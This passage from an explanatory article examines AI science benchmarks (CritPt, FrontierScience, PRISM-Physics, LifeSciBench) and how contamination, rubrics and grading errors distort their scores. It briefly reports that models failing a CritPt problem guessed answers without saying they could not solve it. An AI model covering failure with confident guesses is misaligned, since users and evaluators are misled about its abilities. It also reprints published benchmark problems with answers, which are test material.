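- The model may have practised on so many similar problems that it can fill in a template.
- An agent may find the answer during the test.

Whether the first three count as contamination depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Reading published case reports is ordinary preparation for a test of medical knowledge, but it spoils a test of whether a model can reach the diagnosis from the evidence.

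BrowseComp is meant to test web search, but models can answer many of its questions from memory. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the tasks without search or browsing tools. Leaked questions may account for some of this, but a model could also have learned the underlying facts from ordinary web pages. The newer LiveBrowseComp keeps adding questions about recent events. Designers of science tests cannot rely on recent events in the same way, but they can write new problems. *TheoPhysEval* presents new problems that physicists wrote for a test that allows web search.

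A drawback of keeping a test set private is that outsiders have to trust the owner's checks. Outsiders found many of HLE's wrong answer keys because they could read the questions and the keys.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If leaked answers were the main reason benchmarks stop being useful, private benchmarks should stay useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests this and other hypotheses. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score near the highest level anyone has reached, and their scores are so close that chance could explain the differences.

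Their index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S is close to 1 when the difference is much smaller than SE, and close to 0 when it is much larger. Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE with √n instead of n, the number of questions, so that the few very large benchmarks in their sample do not dominate the results.

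For a test of 198 questions with top scores of 96% and 94%, this formula gives an error of 8.2 points. R is then 0.24 and S is 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. The usual formula with n gives an error of 2.2 points and an S of only 0.43. Across the whole sample, switching to the usual formula left the order of the benchmarks much the same, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category.

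Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation by the study's preferred measure. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, with no statistically significant difference. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, although the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself. The link with size arises partly because the measure's formula assigns a larger error to smaller tests.

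Akhtar and colleagues conclude that designers should not rely on private test sets alone to keep a benchmark useful. This is sensible, because models can learn to solve private problems without seeing them. But the finding does not mean that private sets fail to prevent contamination. The saturation index depends mainly on the gap between top models, so leaked answers that raised every top model's score by ten points would barely change it. A public benchmark with inflated scores can therefore be as saturated as a private one with accurate scores.

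The evidence on private sets is also very thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private benchmarks became saturated at half the 48% rate of the whole sample, two or more of the four would be saturated about a quarter of the time. The study rejects the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but four cases cannot rule out a large difference. Its evidence about speed is also indirect, because it compared the latest available scores of benchmarks of different ages instead of following each benchmark from its release.

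### Who can see a private set

Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 very difficult mathematics problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark used to test models from OpenAI and its competitors. But Epoch AI discloses on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

Access to the problems could give OpenAI an advantage even without training on them. Its researchers can see which topics and kinds of answer come up, and they can try different models and settings on real problems before an official run. Access is not evidence that OpenAI trained a model on the problems.

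Epoch AI could look for such an advantage by scoring the problems OpenAI can see separately from the rest. If OpenAI's model led a competitor by 12 points on the accessible problems and by 3 on the rest, early access would be a likely cause. Comparing the model with a competitor helps account for the possibility that one group of problems may be harder. Equal leads would suggest that OpenAI's models had not memorised particular problems, but general preparation for FrontierMath's style could raise their scores on both groups.

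## CritPt: unpublished research problems with answers that are hard to guess

CritPt is a benchmark of 71 physics problems, which more than 50 physicists wrote based on their own research. The name stands for "Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test" and plays on "critical point". A team led by Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois released it in September 2025. The team published one problem with a full solution and withheld the answers to the other 70 problems, which make up the test set.

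To stop models from looking up the answers, the team asked for unpublished results, in forms that are hard to guess. Each problem, called a challenge, resembles a small research project. The team also broke the challenges into 190 smaller questions, called checkpoints, to find out which parts of a project models can already do.

### From research projects to test questions

The contributors came from 30 institutions and ranged from senior PhD students to professors. About a third of the challenges involve condensed matter physics (the study of solids and liquids), and nearly half cover more than one field. Topics include cell growth, black holes, and using a gravitational-wave detector to search for dark matter.

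According to *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, many challenges change a published result so that the known answer no longer applies. Others apply a known method to a system it does not obviously fit, or ask for a step that a published calculation left out. Some draw on failed attempts and tedious calculations that physicists rarely write up. Solvers need only public knowledge, but the answers should not be on any web page.

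Contributors first spent at least an hour learning about language models and the rules for a good question. They then wrote a problem and a solution, often in more detail than a journal paper gives. Most problems went through three or more rounds of revision with the coordinators, and the most complex went through up to ten. Physicists from neighbouring fields then reviewed each problem, and others checked the derivations.

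On average, each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work, about 20 times as much as a GPQA question. (Epoch AI describes the 40 hours as review time, but the figure covers the whole job of creating a challenge.)

The team read AI models' answers to draft problems to find ambiguous wording and loopholes, but says it avoided selecting for problems that a particular model failed. So, unlike HLE's, CritPt's low first scores were not guaranteed by the selection process. However, contributors could test their problems on leading models, and some may have kept revising until the models failed. This would favour faulty problems, as HLE's filter does, but less strongly.

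The physicists compare the challenges to warm-up exercises a supervisor might give a new graduate student. This is their own judgement, since the team reported no human scores.

### The published example

The published challenge is about errors in a quantum computer that encodes two "logical" qubits in four physical ones. This code lets the machine detect many errors but not correct them, so the user discards any run with a detected error. The solver must find how often the remaining runs are right, as a function of p, the chance that a two-qubit operation (a gate) goes wrong. A faulty gate produces one of 15 equally likely errors.

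Checkpoint 1 starts with a simple circuit in which two gates create two separate pairs of linked qubits. The solver has to find the chance that all four qubits end up in the intended state. Three of the 15 errors happen to leave a linked pair unchanged, so each gate does damage with probability 12p/15. Both pairs are intact with probability

F₁ = (1 − 12p/15)²

Checkpoint 2 asks for the same chance among the runs that survive error detection. The 12 harmful errors fall into three types of four errors each, so each type has probability 4p/15. The code only checks whether the two pairs match. Damage to one pair therefore shows up, but the same type of damage to both pairs goes unnoticed. This happens with probability 3 × (4p/15)², or 16p²/75. Every surviving run is either intact or damaged in this hidden way, so the share of surviving runs that are right is

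F₂ = F₁/(F₁ + 16p²/75)

At an error rate of 1%, F₁ is 98.4% and F₂ is 99.998%. The second answer contains the first, so a mistake in F₁ would carry over to F₂.

Checkpoint 3 is the full challenge question. Its circuit prepares a different state, using five gates and an extra qubit that serves as another alarm. As in checkpoint 2, the solver has to list the possible errors, discard the detected ones, and work out how many of the rest do damage, but the answer uses neither of the earlier formulas. The list is much longer because each gate has 16 possible outcomes (15 errors or none), so two gates have 256 combinations and five have just over a million. An error after an early gate also passes through the later gates and can spread to other qubits. The expert who analysed the problem says a solver needs to write a program.

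The answer is F₃ = 1 − N/D, where

N = (16/25)p² − (128/125)p³ + (2048/3375)p⁴ − (32768/253125)p⁵

D = 1 − (68/15)p + (704/75)p² − (32768/3375)p³ + (253952/50625)p⁴ − (262144/253125)p⁵

D is the chance that a run survives, and N is the chance that it survives with hidden damage. N has no term linear in p, so a single error cannot cause hidden damage. F₃ is easy to check at p = 15/16, where every gate leaves its qubits completely random. The two logical qubits are then equally likely to be in any of four states, so F₃ should be 1/4, and it is.

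OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model in the first experiments, solved checkpoints 1 and 2 in all five attempts without tools but failed checkpoint 3 every time. When it could run code, it solved the full challenge in four of five attempts, so on this problem it had mostly lacked a way to do the long count. Other models, none of which had tools, guessed at checkpoint 3. Some of the worst responses only restated the problem and gave an answer such as 1. No model that failed reported that it could not solve the problem.

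### Why the answers are hard to guess

Because the question asks for the whole formula, a guess of 1 fails. If it had asked only for the value of F₃ at an error rate of 1%, which is 0.99993, a grader with a tolerance of 0.01% would have accepted 1.

Many results in physics are simple values such as 0, 1/2 or π, and some quantities are the same for very different systems. A model can get these right without a correct derivation. Contributors therefore chose quantities that depend on the details of the system, and most answers include a long decimal, a large whole number or a complicated expression. When a yes-or-no question was unavoidable, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if every answer was right. With five such questions, random guessing succeeds one time in 32, compared with one time in two for a single question.

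Some challenges ask for a Python function, a short program that takes inputs and returns a result. The grader runs the function on inputs chosen by experts and compares the results with those of the reference solution. CritPt's grader checks the published example as a formula, but the example also shows why testing at several points helps. Suppose a model submitted F₂, the formula for the simpler circuit, as its answer to checkpoint 3:

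| Error rate p | F₂ (submitted) | F₃ (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99998 | 0.99993 |
| 0.1 | 0.9975 | 0.9914 |
| 0.5 | 0.871 | 0.553 |
| 15/16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two formulas agree at both ends of the table, where a solver can most easily check them without the full calculation. They also agree to within 0.01% at an error rate of 1%. A grader that tested only those three points with that tolerance would accept the wrong formula, but one test at 0.5 would show that it is wrong.

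Setting F₂ equal to F₃ and clearing the fractions gives p² times a polynomial of degree five, so the formulas can agree at no more than six values of p. Seven exact tests at different values would therefore always tell them apart. With a tolerance, seven tests may not be enough, and the choice of test points matters more than their number.

These formats make a correct guess very unlikely. They are less effective against pattern-matching, because a model that has memorized the derivation in a contributor's paper may need to change only one or two steps to solve the problem.

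### How the grading server can go wrong

In the original procedure, a model first solves the problem in free-form text. In response to a second prompt, it copies the final answer into a code template, and a grading server compares the result with the answer key. Separating the two steps lets the model reason without also having to format its answer, although it can still make a mistake in copying.

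The server compares numbers using a tolerance set by the expert, or to 12 significant digits if the result is exact. It uses SymPy, a program for algebra, to compare formulas, and it runs functions on the test inputs. If an answer has several parts, every part must match.

Each of these methods can reject a correct answer:

- A model that writes 0.3333 for an exact answer of 1/3 fails at 12 digits.
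- SymPy sometimes cannot show that two equal formulas are equal, so the team added its own routines for the harder expressions.
- A correct function can run out of time. The limit is 30 seconds unless the expert allows more.

Requiring every part of an answer to match lowers scores, as does requiring correct answers to every variant of an altered problem. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of five numbers right 90% of the time will get the whole answer right only 59% of the time.

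Some problems with the server emerged only after a year of use. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, which runs CritPt on new models, adopted what it calls "grading robustness improvements" from the CritPt team and regraded every model on the revised benchmark. It did not publish how the changes affected scores.

The CritPt team avoided using an AI judge, although one would recognise more equivalent answers, because wording and format can sway such judges and the physics may be too hard for them. The second concern is smaller when the judge only has to compare an answer with the reference answer.

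### Full challenges, checkpoints and code

In the first experiments, each model tried every challenge five times. The team also gave each model the checkpoints in order, in one conversation. In one version the model had only its own earlier answers, and in the other it saw the expert's answer to each checkpoint before attempting the next. The team tested GPT-5 with code execution as well, and with both code execution and web search.

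| Model | Full challenges | Checkpoints, own earlier answers | Checkpoints, expert's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with code and web search | 12.6% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 with code | 10.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 1.4% | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.1% | 5.1% | 6.6% |

Models that answered without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, solved no full challenges at all.

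Without tools, GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high on checkpoints as on full challenges. Giving it the expert's answers to earlier checkpoints raised its checkpoint score by just 4.7 points, so mistakes carried over from earlier steps explain only a little of its trouble with checkpoints. The first checkpoint of each challenge has no earlier answer to build on, so the gain must come from the 117 later ones, where it averages about 7.5 points. Even if all of GPT-5's successes had been on later checkpoints, it would have solved only 32% of them with the expert's answers.

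This comparison may understate how much the steps depend on each other. In the published example, the answer to checkpoint 2 doesn't directly help with checkpoint 3, because the solver needs to reuse the method, not the result. A model that got checkpoint 2 right through confused reasoning would gain nothing from seeing the correct formula.

Code nearly doubled GPT-5's score on full challenges, while web search added only two points. The team takes the small gain from search as confirmation that the answers are search-proof. The result is consistent with that claim but only weakly supports it. Two points is seven more correct answers in 350 attempts, which could be due to chance or to two challenges where search helped. On the published example, search lowered the score from four correct attempts to two. The experiment also provides little evidence about what the stronger search agents of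 2026 could find.

The team counted a challenge as "consistently solved" if a model solved it in at least four of five attempts. By this measure, GPT-5 scored 4.3% without tools, 8.6% with code, and 10.0% with code and search, and every other model scored zero. The team calls this a sharp drop and a sign that models behave very randomly on hard physics.

The team's description doesn't seem to fit GPT-5, which got most of its correct answers without tools from three challenges that it solved consistently. Its 5.7% score comes from 20 correct answers in 350 attempts, and those three challenges account for at least 12 of the 20. The description fits Gemini 2.5 Pro better. Its seven correct answers were spread over at least three challenges, and it solved none of them more than three times.

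### Errors in the problems

Some problems still contained errors after the 40 hours of work that went into each challenge. For its September 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements (44%), which had missing information, ambiguous wording or typos. Anthropic calls the corrected set CritPT-Corrected and uses it internally, with 16 attempts at each problem and Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

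A flaw in a problem statement does not always lower a model's score, since a solver may work out what a typo was meant to say, but missing information is more serious. If the published example had not mentioned that the user discards runs with detected errors, a solver could reasonably have counted those runs as failures. At an error rate of 1%, the solver's answer to checkpoint 2 would then have been 98.4% instead of 99.998%, and the grader would have marked a sound derivation wrong.

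Physicists who have worked on a project for years can easily leave out an assumption that seems obvious to them. A second physicist would be most likely to notice the gap when trying to solve the problem from its statement alone, as GPQA's validators did. The CritPt team describes checking the problem and the derivation during its review, but does not mention any such attempt.

The CritPt team and other physicists have since reviewed the 70 test challenges for CritPt v2 and corrected underspecified statements, errors and typos. An outside audit also suggests that some challenges were flawed. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the 54 challenges the auditors kept, counting a challenge as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct.

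### The 40-question hard subset

When Artificial Analysis added CritPt v2 to its Intelligence Index in October 2026, it found that 30 of the 70 challenges no longer separated the best models. Seven frontier models had solved each of those 30 in all five attempts. The index now uses only the other 40, and the list of those 40 is private.

A challenge that every model solves 99% of the time has only a 70% chance of meeting the standard of 35 correct answers in a row, so the hard subset probably still contains a few easy challenges.

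The selection also concentrates any remaining errors, as HLE's filter did, because a challenge with a wrong answer key will almost certainly be among the 40. If three of the 70 challenges still had wrong keys, they would make up 4% of the full set but 7.5% of the hard subset, and a physicist who solved every challenge in the subset correctly would score 92.5%.

### Scores with and without a harness

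CritPt scores now come from two quite different tests. In the original version, models answer all 70 challenges without a harness (software that gives the model tools). In late 2025, The Decoder reported the first results from Artificial Analysis, which were 9.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 4.9% for GPT-5.1. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 32% by September 2026 and that GPT-6 Astra did no better. Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page, at 35.7%.

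On CritPt v2, models can write and run Python programs on a computer with no internet access. They have up to 50 turns to submit an answer. Artificial Analysis averages the scores from five attempts at each challenge. A model scores zero on an attempt if it runs out of turns before answering or if its provider's safety filter blocks it.

Artificial Analysis published the first scores on the hard subset on 27 October 2026, before the November regrading. They also set an upper limit on each model's score on all 70 challenges, which it would reach by solving the 30 easier ones every time:

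| Model | Hard subset (40 challenges) | Highest possible score on all 70 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 84% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 78% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% | 69% |

The strongest models are probably close to their upper limits, because seven frontier models solved all 30 of the easier challenges every time. The three-point gap between the top two models equals about one challenge, far less than the sampling error on so small a set.

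GPT-6 Astra therefore scores about 32% on the original test and perhaps 80% or more on the full revised one. On the revised test, the model could run code and work over many turns, and the challenges had fewer errors. The published scores do not show how much each change contributed. Code alone added about five points for GPT-5 in 2025, but a stronger model may gain much more from it. To separate the effects, a tester would have to run the same model on both versions of the problems, with and without the harness.

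The CritPt team suggested at release that a benchmark like this could resist new generations of models "for a substantial amount of time". Thirteen months later, at least seven models could solve 30 of its 70 challenges on every attempt.

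## FrontierScience: grading the steps of a research task

FrontierScience, which OpenAI released in December 2025, gives partial credit on its hardest tasks, whereas a model that makes one slip at the end of a long CritPt derivation scores zero for the whole challenge. FrontierScience has an Olympiad set of 100 short-answer questions in the style of international science competitions, and a Research set of 60 open-ended tasks like those a scientist might face in the middle of a project. Each research task has a ten-point rubric, which an AI model uses to mark the responses.

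### Who wrote the questions, and which ones survived

Forty-two former olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote the olympiad questions, and forty-five scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote the research tasks. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI asked for new problems but let writers adapt known ideas. At least one other expert reviewed each olympiad question, and at least two reviewed each research task. If the writer and a reviewer could not agree, the team dropped the question.

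Experts then chose the 160 published questions from a pool of more than 700. OpenAI keeps the rest private to check for contamination. It did not test any people on the questions, so there is no human score to compare with.

Writers also tried their drafts on OpenAI's internal models. They had to change any olympiad question a model solved. If a model scored highly on a research task, the team discarded the task or rewrote much of it. This is a milder form of the adversarial filtering used for Humanity's Last Exam, but FrontierScience's filter models all came from one company.

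That can distort comparisons between companies. Suppose an OpenAI model and a competitor's model each solve 60 of 100 draft questions, and 45 of those are the same. Removing every question the OpenAI model solved leaves 40, of which the competitor's model solves 15. The two models now score 0% and 38%, although they did equally well on the full set. The real effect must be far smaller, because the filtering was only partial and the models OpenAI later tested were not necessarily the ones it had used for filtering. Wang and colleagues still expect some bias against OpenAI's models.

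The rule that problems must be new did not always keep out familiar answers. In a published physics question, two bodies a distance R apart circle their common centre of mass, and the lighter one has a fraction α of the total mass. The solver must find where a small third mass can keep pace with them on the far side of the heavier body, to first order in α. In units where R and the rotation rate are both 1, the third mass stays in place at a distance r from the centre if

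r = (1 − α)/(r − α)² + α/(r + 1 − α)²

Setting r = 1 + δ and dropping higher-order terms gives 1 + δ = 1 − 2δ + 5α/4, so δ = 5α/12 and the distance is R(1 + 5α/12). This position is the third Lagrange point, and the formula is standard, so a model could recall it instead of deriving it in four lines.

### A research task and its ten points

One of the published chemistry tasks concerns plastics that conduct electricity. Chemists have good plastics that carry positive charge but fewer that carry electrons. The task describes a new electron-carrying polymer made in two stages. First, a molybdenum catalyst links small ring-shaped molecules into a soluble chain that does not conduct. Then a weak base, triethylamine, and a mild oxidant remove hydrogen from the chain, leaving the alternating single and double bonds that a conducting plastic needs.

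The solver must explain why the chemists chose this route, how the second stage works under such mild conditions, how the polymer's structure determines its electronic properties, and why the approach matters. The rubric awards one point for each of these:

| What the response must explain | How the point divides |
|---|---|
| Why a soluble intermediate helps | One third each for easier processing, control of chain length, and a preserved order of units |
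| Why the molybdenum catalyst suits this molecule better than a ruthenium one | |
| That the base and the oxidant form a "charge-transfer complex", which lets a weak base start the reaction | |
| How that complex activates a carbon–hydrogen bond | |
| That each unit loses two electrons and two protons, what drives this, and where the electrons go | |
| Why the finished chain is flat | |
| Why flatness helps charge move along and between chains | |
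| Which chemical groups make the chain accept electrons easily | Half for the groups, half for the two ways they act |
| What follows from accepting electrons easily | Half for easier charging, half for stability afterwards |
| How the polymer meets demands that usually conflict | |

A response passes with seven points or more. The reported score is the percentage of responses that pass, so a response with 6.5 points counts the same as one with zero.

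The grader is GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. It receives the task, the response and the rubric, scores each rubric item in turn and adds up the points. It is instructed to follow the rubric even if the rubric seems wrong. This keeps the marking consistent, but mistakes in the rubric directly affect the score.

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes part of a graded response to another chemistry task. The task concerns what happens when chemists alter the nitrogen atoms that bridge the parts of the ring in phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules used as dyes. On the six rubric items shown, each worth one point, the response earned 1, 0, ½, ½, ½ and 0. It failed, because full marks on the other four points would have brought its total to only 6.5.

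It earned its one full point for explaining that the traditional method builds the ring in a single step and gives little control over the bridging positions, though the task description already included almost exactly that explanation.

### Scores, effort and the pass mark

GPT-5.2 had the best results at launch, with 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad set, and the older GPT-5 tied GPT-5.2 on the Research set. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71% and 18% on the Olympiad and Research sets, respectively, and Grok 4 scored 66% and 16%. None of the models could browse the web.

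The 52-point gap between GPT-5.2's two scores does not mean that research tasks are three times as hard, because the pass mark changes the scale. Suppose a model has the same chance of earning each of ten one-point items, and the items are independent:

| Average share of points | Responses with at least 7 points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 54% | 25% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 88% |

A model that passes a quarter of the tasks may therefore be earning more than half of the points. Near the middle of the scale, a small gain in points can also produce a large gain in the pass rate. With more time to reason, GPT-5.2 rose from 18% to 25% on the Research set, a gain that requires only about four more points per hundred in this simple model. On the Olympiad set, which gives no partial credit, more reasoning raised its score from 67.5% to 77.1%.

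OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse on the Research set at high effort than at medium effort. Wang and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it, but it may be due to chance. Each score is an average over 60 tasks, with 30 attempts per task. At pass rates of 25% or less, random variation between attempts can by itself give the difference between two such scores a standard error of up to 1.4 percentage points.

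As of May 2026, the highest Research score was 33.4%, by ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, according to Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, a page that collects published results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20%. With only 60 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks can be as large as 5.6 points, so Seed's eight-point lead over GPT-5.2 is at best weak evidence that it is better at this kind of task. All of these models are older than GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

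### Do rubric points measure reasoning?

The case for rubrics is that a final answer doesn't show most of the work. A response to the polymer task might get the chemistry of the second stage right but misjudge why the chain is flat, and a single number or phrase could not record that partial success. Many research questions also have no single answer to check.

But a rubric describes one expert's good answer. Two of the ten points in the polymer task require the charge-transfer complex, a mechanism labeled "proposed" in the rubric. A chemist might argue that the weak base removes only a few protons at a time, and that the oxidant pulls the reaction forward by consuming the product immediately. That answer would lose both points even if it were correct, and could lose only one more and still pass. OpenAI told writers to make rubric items independent of each other, but a response that misses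 the first of these two points can hardly earn the second.

Some points depend on knowing a particular experiment. One phthalocyanine item requires the response to explain how the reaction changes when potassium or caesium ions replace sodium. Other items are about rings with 16 and 17 shared electrons, numbers that do not appear in the question. A solver who doesn't know which molecules the writer had in mind cannot work them out from the text, so these points reward recall or a lucky guess about the intended paper.

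Other points require very little. In a published plasma physics task, the solver earns a rubric point for following the question's instruction to consider only the first two terms of an infinite series.

The grader also sees only the response, so a rubric cannot show how the model reached it. The model may have written the response around a remembered conclusion, as apparently happened in QFT-Bench. A model may also work through a step but lose the point for it by leaving it out of a concise answer. Rubric scores are therefore better evidence that a model can produce a complete scientific explanation than that it reasoned its way there.

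### PRISM-Physics: a solution as a graph

PRISM-Physics is a benchmark that also scores steps, but it allows for the fact that a solver may skip some of them. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, represent each reference solution as a graph in which arrows run from each formula to the formulas that depend on it. If a response contains a formula from the graph, it earns credit for that formula and for everything leading up to it:

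score = (matched formulas + all formulas they depend on)/(all formulas in the graph)

The ball rolling down a slope makes a small example. With β for the ball's angular acceleration, the graph could contain five formulas:

1. mg sin θ − f = ma
2. fR = (2/5)mR²β
3. a = Rβ
4. f = (2/5)ma, from 2 and 3
5. a = (5/7)g sin θ, from 1 and 4

A response that contains only formula 4 earns credit for formulas 2, 3 and 4, or 60%. If it also contains formula 1 and then an algebra mistake, it earns 80%. A response that contains only formula 5 earns 100%, whether the model derived it or remembered it.

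AI models write and check the graphs, but a program rather than an AI judge decides whether two formulas match. The program first replaces physical constants with a standard form. Then it assigns random values between 2 and 20 to all but one variable and solves both equations for that variable. The formulas match if the solutions agree in every successful trial and there are at least ten such trials.

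Zhao and colleagues prove that their scoring rule is the only one that satisfies three conditions they set. The proof takes the reference graph as given, though, and a physicist can often solve a problem another way. Someone who used conservation of energy for the rolling ball would get full marks for the right answer, but if they made a mistake in the last line, they might match none of the five formulas and score zero.

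The rule can also give far too much credit. In one published example, the task is to find the charge density that produces a given electric field, and then the total charge Q. The graph has 24 formulas, all leading to the last one, Q = 0, so under the published rule a response of just "Q = 0" earns credit for every step. One of those steps is the charge density, and the reference solution's answer for it is wrong. For the field as printed, the density is ε₀Ae^(−br)(1 − br)/r², with no point charge at the centre.

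GPT-5 at high effort gave the right final answer to 29.4% of the problems and earned 54.1% of the step credit. If each right answer earned full credit, the model reached about 35% of the formulas on average in the problems it failed. Some of those failures may be errors in the final-answer grading, which researchers at Yale later checked. The problems come from a published book of PhD qualifying questions with solutions, so recall could account for part of either score.

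More reasoning did not always help here either. GPT-5's final-answer score was 24.7% at low effort, 20.4% at medium and 29.4% at high.

### LifeSciBench: 750 tasks from biology and drug research

OpenAI applied the rubric method on a much larger scale in June 2026. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, all with PhDs and at least two years of experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The rubrics contain 19,020 items, about 25 per task. More than half of the tasks come with files such as gel images, DNA sequences or spreadsheets. Unlike in FrontierScience, models may browse the web freely. Reviewers had to check that each task needed more than memory or a simple lookup.

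A response passes if it earns 70% of the points, and Liu and colleagues report the average share of points as well:

| Model | Average share of points | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's own model for the life sciences, passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those with files or web links. There were 171 tasks that none of the five models ever passed. Without human scores, it is unclear how many of these are hard and how many have a rubric that even a good scientist would fail.

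Another 453 experts rated the tasks, and in more than 96% of the ratings they agreed that the tasks were realistic, well grounded and useful. Rating a task is easier than solving it, and the published rubrics contain problems that the raters may have missed. In one task, the solver receives data from a cervical tumour and must name the one or two most promising targeted therapies. The rubric awards three points for each of five target molecules. A response that follows the instruction and names only NECTIN4 and HER3, the two recommended later in the rubric, gets nine fewer of these points than a response that lists all five.

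A DNA-assembly task has the opposite problem, because partial credit lets a response pass despite a fatal error. The solver designs short DNA strands to join three fragments and insert them into a larger molecule. The pieces join only where their four-letter ends are complementary. The last end must be TGAC, and that item is worth 6 of the rubric's 100 points. A response with GTCA there and everything else correct would pass with 94%, even though the assembly would fail in the laboratory.

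Models do poorly on tasks that require such exact outputs. GPT-Rosalind passed 14.8% of the tasks with numerical answers and 24.0% of those that required a sequence or chemical structure. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) suggests that stricter marking may partly explain these low pass rates. The assembly example suggests that even some of the answers that passed were not usable designs.

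### How well AI graders agree with experts

A pass mark makes the scores very sensitive to grading errors. The model in the earlier table that earns 54% of the points passes 25% of the tasks. Its pass rate would rise to 48% if the grader gave every response one point too many, and fall to 9% if the grader gave every response one point too few.

OpenAI told FrontierScience's rubric writers to keep the difference between human and AI marks to half a point or less. Wang and colleagues report that the two did not meaningfully differ, but they give no figures. The marking may also favour OpenAI's models, because GPT-5 marks its own responses and those of closely related models, and may make the same mistakes they do. This bias could offset the one from question selection, but nobody has published a measurement of either.

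Liu and colleagues describe a study for LifeSciBench in which experts marked a sample of responses with the same rubrics. They list the comparisons they made, including how often the expert and the automated grader agreed on a pass, but don't report the results.

For PRISM-Physics, two experts marked DeepSeek-V3's solutions to 70 problems. Zhao and colleagues compared the experts' ranking of the solutions with the rankings from three automatic methods, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The graph method reached 0.346, which means that, leaving ties aside, it put two solutions in the same order as the experts about two times in three. An AI judge that marked each solution only as right or wrong reached 0.294, and an earlier step-scoring method that relies on an AI model reached 0.213. With 70 solutions, the standard error of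 each figure is roughly 0.08, so the graph method's lead over the AI judge could easily be chance.

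## The Yale re-grading of six physics benchmarks

An answer may be marked wrong because of an error by the model, an error by the grader or a flaw in the question. In September 2026, Sous and colleagues, physicists at Yale, published a count of all three across six physics benchmarks. They found 308 errors and attributed only 19 to the model they were testing, GPT-5.6 Sol. After corrections, its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt.

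The audit is strong evidence that the published scores were too low. But the three scores rose for different reasons, and part of the CritPt increase probably comes from giving the model tools.

### How the auditors chose what to check

Three of the benchmarks draw on existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics uses questions from PhD qualifying exams. Specialists wrote the other three: CritPt, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), and CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory. The audit covered only text questions with a definite final answer.

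The 39 auditors were professors and graduate researchers, nearly all at Yale. Jump Trading, a trading firm, supported the work with a gift, and two of its staff were among the core contributors.

On four benchmarks, the auditors saved time by looking only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each of 202 HLE-Physics questions, with tools on the fifth, and failed 98. It also had up to five attempts at each of the 100 PHYBench questions with published solutions, and failed 56. It had one attempt at each question in random samples of 100 from PRISM-Physics and 100 from UGPhysics, and failed 74 and 22 respectively.

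On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the auditors reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. They covered all 50 CMT questions but only 56 of CritPt's 70 challenges, because they lacked experts for the rest.

### Model, grader or benchmark

Each case received one label. A model error means that the question and the answer key are sound but the model's answer is wrong. A grader error means that the question, the key and the model's answer are all sound, but the grader rejected the answer. A benchmark error means that the question or the key is defective, for example because the key is wrong or the question omits an assumption that a solver cannot infer.

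| Benchmark | Total | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| All six | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

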